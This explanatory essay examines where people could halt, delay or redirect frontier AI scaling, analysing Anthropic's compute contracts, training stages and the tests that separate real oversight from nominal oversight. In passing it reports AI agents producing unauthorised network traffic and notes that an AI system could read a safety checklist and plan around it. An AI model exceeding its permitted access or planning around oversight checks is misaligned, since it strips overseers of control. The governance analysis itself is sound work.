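# Decision points where humans could halt or redirect AI scaling

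## How AI is scaled up and who decides at each stage

AI scaling means making artificial intelligence more capable by using more computing power, data and money to train and run it. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do this at the largest scale. Each new model results from a series of decisions that starts years before anyone can use it. Investors and lenders put up money, a company orders chips, and somebody builds a data center and finds power for it. Later, people inside the company start training the model, let their colleagues use it and offer it to customers.

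A decision point is a moment in this chain when identifiable people choose whether a stage goes ahead. Some researchers and some heads of AI companies think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether the people at these points could stop or redirect the work.

### Compute, training and use

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025, required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how a government could run such a project safely, describes this requirement (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). An advanced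 AI chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 100,000 of them would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26. If they averaged 40 percent of their peak, they would take about a month.

The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that independent experts write for governments, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

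Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a person or a program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually alternate between reinforcement learning and testing until the model does what they want.

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and models that reason at length before answering use much more of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute during inference. A halt that covered only pretraining would still let developers improve models in both ways.

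Companies can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public. They can also deploy it internally, using it within the company before or without releasing it publicly. Staff might use it to write code or run experiments, or have it work on the next model.

### One model's path

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example because the company published dates for the model's last stages. The financing and hardware stages are easier to see in contracts that Anthropic signed in 2026, mostly for later models. The table shows the usual order. Its times are rough estimates based on contract dates and the length of each stage, and companies differ.

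| Stage | Who normally decides | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Board and chief executive, with investors and lenders | One to several years |
| Chip orders | Board and chief executive, with chip suppliers and cloud companies | One to five years |
| Site and power | Data-center owner, local authorities, electric utility | One to several years |
| Pretraining | Chief executive | Several months |
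| Reinforcement learning | Research leads | Weeks to months |
| Internal use | Chief executive and safety staff | Weeks |
| Release | Chief executive, sometimes a regulator | None |
| Withdrawal | Chief executive or a government | After release |

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board that oversees this money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

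Lenders are a less obvious part of the chain. Forkast describes a company set up to buy Google's AI chips with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, the chip company that helps design and supply them, backs the debt with its own credit. For that batch of hardware, Broadcom's willingness to back the loan therefore matters at least as much as Anthropic's own credit.

Companies commit to chip orders furthest in advance. In April 2026, the month it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom to obtain about 3.5 gigawatts of chip capacity from 2027 through 2031 (the industry measures large orders by the electricity they draw). The investor site InterCapital lists this agreement alongside a promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic was buying hardware for models that nobody had yet designed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's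 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and at as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn also reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers.

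One large lease is much easier to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a cluster of more than 220,000 chips drawing over 300 megawatts, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, so a rival can also cut off Anthropic's access to these chips.

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX decides where to build the data centers. The builder then needs permission from local authorities and a connection from a utility, and both have become harder to get. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions growing opposition to data centers around the United States and reports that less new capacity than expected will come online within a year.

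Once the hardware is running, the company itself makes the next decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The technical and safety document that accompanied Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, *System Card* (2026), gives little information about who approved the start of pretraining or the move to later training. It records that Anthropic saved copies of the model during training, and that early signs pointed to very strong general capabilities.

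Those signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The reviewers wanted to be sure that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement on April 7.

Anthropic then decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. In its tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a few partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. It says in a footnote that its safety policy did not require this restriction, so the company's leaders held the model back at their own discretion.

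The restraint covered one model, and nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a successor that was modestly better still at hacking tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and gave Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners.

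If customers reach a model through servers that the company controls, the company can withdraw it by switching off access, and a government with authority over the company may be able to order it to do so. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

### Three views of the chain

At each of these stages somebody could have refused. The claim examined here is that scaling is a series of real choices, which the people involved could make differently. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes an influential case for this claim. Katja Grace, a researcher at the research group AI Impacts, argues against the idea that technology follows a fixed path which nobody can leave. She guesses that "people make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought".

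As evidence, Grace lists technologies that probably have large economic value but that people have avoided, or pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and later accepted rules that prohibited certain experiments. Grace is especially interested in human cloning and the genetic alteration of people, because many countries have barely pursued them even though there is no explicit agreement and a country that pursued them might gain an advantage.

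She also describes a delay that nobody was trying to cause. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Strong demand therefore does not guarantee that a technology will be developed quickly.

The list is better evidence for delay than for permanent stops, and Grace says she is guessing at the economic value of its entries. She would probably not mind the first point, since she complains that people treat any delay short of forever as worthless.

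People who agree that AI's future is open can still disagree about who should decide it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares.

The opposing claim is that any one actor can refuse, but refusing doesn't change what gets built because a rival takes over the work. Grace describes a version of this argument from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and within it the most careful companies. Less careful developers would then reach advanced AI first, and their competence and values would determine the outcome. Grace replies that coming first is worth little if the resulting AI is likely to kill everyone,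 including the winner.

Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks the risks depend heavily on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he wants companies to slow down together, with help from governments and eventually some coordination with China.

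The argument is strong because competitors are so close to one another. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Amodei's figures that the leading US developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six months to a year. If one company stopped alone for a year, someone else could easily build what it had declined to build. Anthropic tells investors much the same thing in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate AI research, and that it will not slow down on its own. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in believing this, but Alexander, who was not selling shares, reached a similar conclusion.

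Another worry is that the stages may be merging, leaving no single moment at which to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they overlap even in ordinary development. For example, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, before the final one existed. The overlap grows when a model in internal use helps to make its successor. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that the main cause is its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

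Parekh divides the process into three phases. In the first, people design the experiments and judge the results with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work while people supervise, and he places the industry in this phase in 2026. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human involved. If routine use of one model already amounts to development of the next, it is unclear when an order not to begin the next one would apply.

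People can try to restore decision points. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints at which a project's staff must make a positive case for safety before they move to the next stage. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a much smaller measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, explains why he finds the offer hopelessly inadequate.

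## How to tell a real decision point from a nominal one

A decision point is nominal if it exists on paper but no one there can stop anything in practice. For example, a company can have a committee, a checklist and a signature line for every release, and still have nobody who could refuse one. Outsiders find it hard to tell nominal decision points from real ones because both usually end in approval.

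*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that can distinguish real decision points from nominal ones. Particular people or institutions have control if they can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to step in when they should have. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish a report has no control in this sense.

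The definition covers what they call institutional control, which means that somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to order a stop. They distinguish it from technical control, which means that engineers can shut the system down. Their paper assumes technical control, which they admit is half of the problem.

They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organization can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

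An adequate answer must include the name of the person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can meet the last requirement by saying so. If any of the four is missing, Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the response as a non-answer.

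The number might be how many decisions someone challenged, changed or stopped. They warn that "a count of stops is not a score", because frequent stops could mean the reviewers are alert or that sloppy work keeps reaching them. They think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

None of this would require a company to slow down. A laboratory could publish the names and numbers on its own as soon as next week, but giving an outsider the power to stop it would need a contract and eventually a law.

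### Seven questions

The three public questions are so broad that a communications department could probably write a plausible reply to each. Seven narrower questions, asked in order, make that harder.

One test of a decision point is who can stop the activity. Rosenbacke and colleagues exclude anyone who may only recommend stopping or request a delay. Another test is who can overrule the decision. If executives can override a committee, they hold the stop authority and the committee only advises them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies with the help of outside experts, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

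Different people can have the authority to impose halts of different lengths. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government-run project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. That person might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The board would make the final decision.

Whether a decision point is real depends partly on what triggers it. If a committee meets only when a product team wants a launch date, it may never hear about a dangerous result during training. It helps to fix a rule in advance, as stock exchanges do when they stop trading after prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to make the choice in a panic. AI companies' rules tend to be vaguer. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that xAI had named the tests it would use for dangerous capabilities but had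 not settled which scores would make it act. She recommends that staff report a capability well before it reaches the level that would force a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even a precise rule leaves some discretion, because somebody has to define the trigger and measure whether the model has reached it.

One test of a real decision point is whether the people who can stop the work get the information they need in time. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig's well blew out in April 2010, BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had programs that allowed workers to stop unsafe work. Official investigators found no evidence that the rig's crew knew of the multiple anomalies, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*. Yet gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* lists an official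 conclusion that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings contributed to the blowout. Both findings can be true if workers saw some of the warnings but nobody put them all together.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar lag at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. No particular ratio of building time to checking time is safe. The warning sign is "review debt", their term for a company starting on a new model before it has dealt with serious questions about the last one.

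If a step can't be undone, as when model weights are released for anyone to download, a stop is useful only beforehand. Governments face a less obvious version of this problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes limits on training that would leave people free to run existing models, because those are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, authorities could still act, but they would also have to monitor how people ran it, including on small clusters of chips, so they would have many more places to police.

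One test of whether a decision point is real is what happens to the person who refuses. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord, and nobody may punish them for it. Several US government agencies have formal channels for dissent, but Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using them. Most agencies forbid retaliation, but it has occasionally happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a decision to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going through.

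They also insist that the person who approves be named, so that this person has something at stake. But people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

One test of a decision point is whether the stop would hold if competitors continued. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would judge. No board can order such a pause by itself. Conditional promises can still have value, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only after a set number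 of laboratories have signed. Until that many have signed, a conditional stop fails this test.

One sign that a decision point is real is that someone has used the stop or rehearsed it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A company that has had no occasion to stop can still practise. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they have successfully tested this in the past year, including on models in internal use.

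Governments have also rehearsed. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Such exercises test whether officials can reach a decision, but a separate drill would be needed to test whether engineers could carry it out.

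### How far the analogies go

Much of the evidence behind these questions comes from banks, factories and oil rigs. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms for saying no, including the Roman veto and the outside auditor. They report that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others, and they think AI companies could begin the same way.

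The collection only weakly supports that hope. Rosenbacke and colleagues picked examples to illustrate principles, so their list doesn't show how many similar rules failed. They say the examples are not evidence that these arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews.

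The comparisons with other industries include failures. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. The comparisons also have limits, because a bank supervisor's authority ends at the national border and a checklist works less well on an AI system that can read it and plan around it.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found the comparison useful for supplying concepts, warning against approaches that had failed and making ambitious proposals respectable. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but copying a nuclear institution does. Some of the scholars she reviewed add that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different policy would have achieved.

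Analogies are therefore more useful for spotting empty authority than for proving that authority is real. The Enron scandal is a good reason to ask who pays an AI company's evaluators, because Enron paid its auditor millions and the auditor approved its accounts. But no number of such cases can show how often a company with good answers to all seven questions would stop.

### Halting, delaying and redirecting

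Halting an activity means ending it, so that it restarts only if someone makes a new decision. Delaying it means doing the same work later. Redirecting means moving people, money or chips to different work, for example from making a model more capable to finding out why it misbehaves.

A company that puts off a training run by two months and then starts the same run with the same goals has only delayed it, though the postponement can easily look like a change of direction. How the company used its staff and chips in the meantime is better evidence than its announcement of whether it changed direction.

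A delay can still be valuable. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of a dangerous technology that nobody can take back. People learn about the technology by developing it, which is risky, and by waiting, which postpones benefits they want soon. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous. So a delay does little good if nobody learns anything during it, or if nobody could halt the work afterwards.

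Waiting also delays what people can learn from building AI systems. According to the same paper, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them.

Some apparent stops have nothing to do with safety. If a power failure interrupts training for four days and engineers resume from the last saved copy, this shows that training can be interrupted, but nobody chose to stop it. Or a company might drop a model because it performs poorly and later cite the decision as an example of caution. One check is whether the company would have released a more capable model with the same safety results. A reason written down before the decision is much more convincing than one given afterwards.

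Historians have the same difficulty with motives. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay about technologies that people delayed or abandoned, attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, though weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

Real stops can also go unrecorded. *Paths Untaken* argues that we probably underestimate how often people have held back, because we know only the documented cases and a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. AI companies also have reasons not to disclose a refusal, which might reveal what a model can do or embarrass the people who built it. At least one of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey had no written policy of telling any outside body when tests showed that an unreleased model exceeded the company's own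 limit for unacceptable risk. Such a company could cancel a dangerous model without outsiders hearing of it.

The lack of any public refusal is therefore weak evidence that nobody has refused. It would be just as wrong to assume that companies have refused in private, especially as they have every reason to announce refusals that make them look good. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company publicly discloses that each decision record exists, names the person who decided and says whether anyone objected, while an independent supervisor keeps the sensitive evidence.

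### Twenty approvals out of twenty

Larkfield, a hypothetical AI company, has a five-member release committee that has approved all 20 models it has considered. The committee looks like a rubber stamp, but a US court that rules on foreign-intelligence surveillance has a similar record. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the government made 250 final requests for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved all of them and modified only eight.

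But the government normally shows the court a draft first. When court officials counted drafts, including those for physical searches, they found that of 257 proposed applications, the court had granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. It had changed or refused about 39 percent.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained the discrepancy in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The government often alters an application, or never files it, after learning that a judge is unlikely to approve it. He reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months. The court was measuring its own influence, and Walton conceded that deciding what counted could be a judgment call. He also pointed out that other courts had rejected only five of 13,593 applications for criminal wiretaps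 from 2008 through 2012. Near-total approval seems to be normal when applicants know what a judge will accept.

Larkfield's 20 approvals therefore reveal very little by themselves. The table shows two sets of invented facts, either of which could lie behind them.

| Question | Working committee | Empty committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Any two members, and the chief executive cannot overrule them | The chief executive, whom the committee advises |
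| What triggers a review? | Preset test scores, at any stage | A product team's request for a launch date |
| Does the information arrive in time? | Members get full test results three weeks ahead | Members get a summary the evening before |
| Can the step still be undone? | Nobody outside has the model yet | Partners have already downloaded the weights |
| What does refusal cost? | A member who forced a retest kept her seat and her bonus | A member who objected lost his seat |
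| Would the stop hold if competitors continued? | One model waited two months after a rival launched | The limits lapse when a rival launches |
| Has anyone used or rehearsed it? | Staff withdrew a model in a drill that outsiders watched | No |

An actual committee would probably have some answers from each column, and some answers matter more than others. If the chief executive can overrule the members at will, or partners already have the model weights, the committee is nominal even if its other answers are good. A committee that has never refused anything could still be real if its members have a veto, get the results early and have practised using both.

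Larkfield's drafts would be especially useful. Its teams may have proposed 26 models, withdrawn six after the committee's questions and changed nine of the others before approval, but the official record would still show 20 approvals out of 20. An outsider would want to know whether the nine changes added safeguards or only reworded the documentation, and whether the engineers would have made them anyway. Dated objections would also help if members wrote them before the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an objection logged afterwards shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed the result.

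Larkfield could also let outsiders submit a model with a serious flaw without telling the committee about it. If the committee approved the model, there would be much more reason to doubt its 20 earlier approvals. If the committee caught the flaw, outsiders would know that it could recognize a dangerous model, but not whether it would turn down a valuable one when a rival was about to launch.

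## Compute purchases and the contracts behind them

A decision to buy computing power fails one of the seven tests almost by definition, because nobody can have the relevant information in time. Directors approve chips for models that don't exist yet, so they have no evaluation results, and anyone who refused on safety grounds would have to rely on a forecast. The financial evidence, such as sales figures and credit ratings, is much better, and the refusals on record at this stage were made for financial reasons.

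### How the contracts work

In a typical cloud contract, a developer commits to spending a minimum amount on a provider's computers over several years and owes that minimum even if it uses less, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus and reported, in a story KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over about a decade. The table covers five of them.

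| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None from the minimum: Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Not reported | Only if one side defaults |
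| xAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly 90 days' notice |

The remaining $20 billion or so is for capacity from the chip company AMD, which also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. The first four rows come to about $414 billion, or 80 percent of the total, and Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the capacity. The Broadcom leases bind both sides. If Broadcom came to think that Anthropic's models were dangerous, it could not end the leases for that reason.

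A company has borrowed roughly $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. The debt is on that company's books, not Anthropic's. Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of it, so the lenders rely first on Anthropic's rent and then on Broadcom.

Data-center builders borrow in much the same way, offering the building and the tenant's lease as security. A lease that the tenant could end whenever a safety test went badly would be poor security, which is probably one reason so few of these contracts allow it.

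### Who can refuse

The buyer's board has the clearest power to refuse. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives its directors some legal protection if they turn down a profitable purchase because they think it is dangerous. The trust that elects most of the directors can also remove them, according to Anthropic's registration statement, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

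There is no public sign that the board has used this power against a compute purchase. The company's reported commitments rose from $518 billion in the confidential prospectus to $895.4 billion on November 2, 2026, and to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first figure covered only six partners, so some of the increase may come from counting more partners.

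Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders on most matters, so in practice investors object by not buying the shares. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors bought the shares despite a warning in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They may have thought the risk was small, or that staying out of the sale would not protect them from it.

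Google, Amazon and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, supply it, buy from it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns that their interests may not match its own. Its registration statement also describes a class of shares that normally carries no vote and is held mainly by strategic business partners, so these companies' influence comes mostly from supplying computers and money. For Amazon, the two are closely linked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a credit line that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity.

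Insurers could in principle refuse cover too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a shortfall would stop a business in an industry where the law or lenders required full cover. Anthropic has disclosed the risk and continued to operate.

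### Cancelled and reduced capacity

Companies sometimes cancel planned capacity. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-center capacity in the United States. A month later, they reported that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe in the previous six months. They thought Microsoft had more capacity than it expected to need, largely because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI.

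Lenders and investors have also refused to fund data centers. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl, an investment firm that had funded other data centers for Oracle, would not back a $10 billion site in Michigan intended for OpenAI. Lenders had been asking for stricter terms. Oracle said the project was going ahead with a different investor.

Broadcom also declined to finance the production of chips for OpenAI unless Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40 percent of them, according to The Information, which described an $18 billion snag in the deal. Broadcom wanted a buyer with good credit, and nothing in the report suggests it was worried about how OpenAI would use the chips.

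None of these refusals was about AI safety, and there seems to be no public case of a board, lender or supplier withholding compute from a leading developer for that reason. The refusals do show that people at this stage have the authority to stop particular deals, since a guarantor can refuse to back an $18 billion project and force it to change.

One company's withdrawal from a deal may not stop scaling. According to the TD Cowen analysts, Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up, and another backer stepped in at the Michigan site. A lender who refuses for financial reasons doesn't mind if someone else makes the loan, but a lender trying to prevent a dangerous model would have failed.

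### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026 is the fullest account of what one developer has promised to pay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) sets out the main figures. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion in commitments equals a little over 13 years of revenue at that rate.

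Anthropic doesn't have to pay the total all at once. The table divides it by period, with yearly averages calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments are slightly larger than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Over the following three years, revenue would have to be about 70 percent higher to cover these contracts, with nothing left for salaries or other expenses.

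That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter and two more quarters like that would be enough. But growth was slowing. Sales had more than doubled in the second quarter, based on the first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion given in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructs the company's finances from public reports. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on extra short-term computing costs and non-cash accounting expenses.

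About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24 percent, is subject to termination rights or to conditions that must be met before the contracts take effect. This is the most that Anthropic could plausibly escape under the contracts' terms. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because some of the conditions concern whether suppliers can raise money, find sites and get regulatory approval, which Anthropic doesn't control.

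The flexible commitments also come due late, making up only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year. But the cancellable SpaceX lease alone costs $15 billion a year, so the prospectus probably leaves most of it out of the total or counts it in some other way. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price.

The other $682 billion or so is about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before fees. Together, these sums would cover the scheduled payments until around the end of 2028 if the company had no revenue and no other costs. It would have other costs, but it isn't close to the point where one lost month of training would make it miss a payment.

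Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and Anthropic might lose access to the computers it needs to earn money.

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It added that such measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. An investor who bought after reading this would find it harder to complain about a similar delay later.

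Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. If he is right, investors have had fair warning of a delay of weeks, but a year-long stop would shock them, and the company's executives presumably know that.

### Do the contracts make it harder to stop later?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the money behind AI is a bet on speed. In their view, capital "will not let the companies slow down" because companies can't undo what they have already built, and investors have priced what is yet to be built on the assumption that development will continue.

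The argument starts with a developer committing to fixed payments that its present revenue can't cover. To increase its revenue, it needs better models than its competitors have. By the time a safety team asks for a halt, the halt threatens the company's ability to pay for computers it ordered years before. A halt then costs the company much more than it would have before the commitment, even though the safety team still has the same authority.

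Anthropic had signed most of these contracts before its recent training delay, which makes the delay a useful test. The company postponed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is apparently the delay that the prospectus mentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

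The contracts did not prevent the delay, and the disclosure in the prospectus did not put investors off. But the delay cost little compared with the sums above. At the rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of computing for research and future models cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion. Even if all that capacity had stood idle, the waste would have been around one percent of the company's cash after the share sale. Spending has probably risen since, though pretraining is only one use of that computing. Better protection against theft also helps shareholders, who would lose a great deal if someone stole the model. The case is good evidence that lock-in leaves room for short delays, but it provides little evidence about long ones.

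A more general reply to the lock-in argument is that chips don't have to stand idle when training stops. Most chips used for training can also run finished models, so a developer could use them to serve paying customers. Some proposals for pacing AI build on this by reserving part of a company's compute for customers.

The reply is convincing for a pause of a few months. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply, with compute as the main limit. It had an obvious interest in telling prospective investors this, but it was also paying for expensive short-term capacity, which a company with plenty of spare chips wouldn't do. If it paused training, it could move customers onto the freed chips and drop some of the short-term rentals, which might even save it money.

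A complete stop would free far more capacity than that. Research and future models took about four times as much of Anthropic's computing budget as customers did, so the company would have to use about five times as much compute for customers to fill all its capacity with paying work. Demand might be that large at lower prices, but nobody has shown this.

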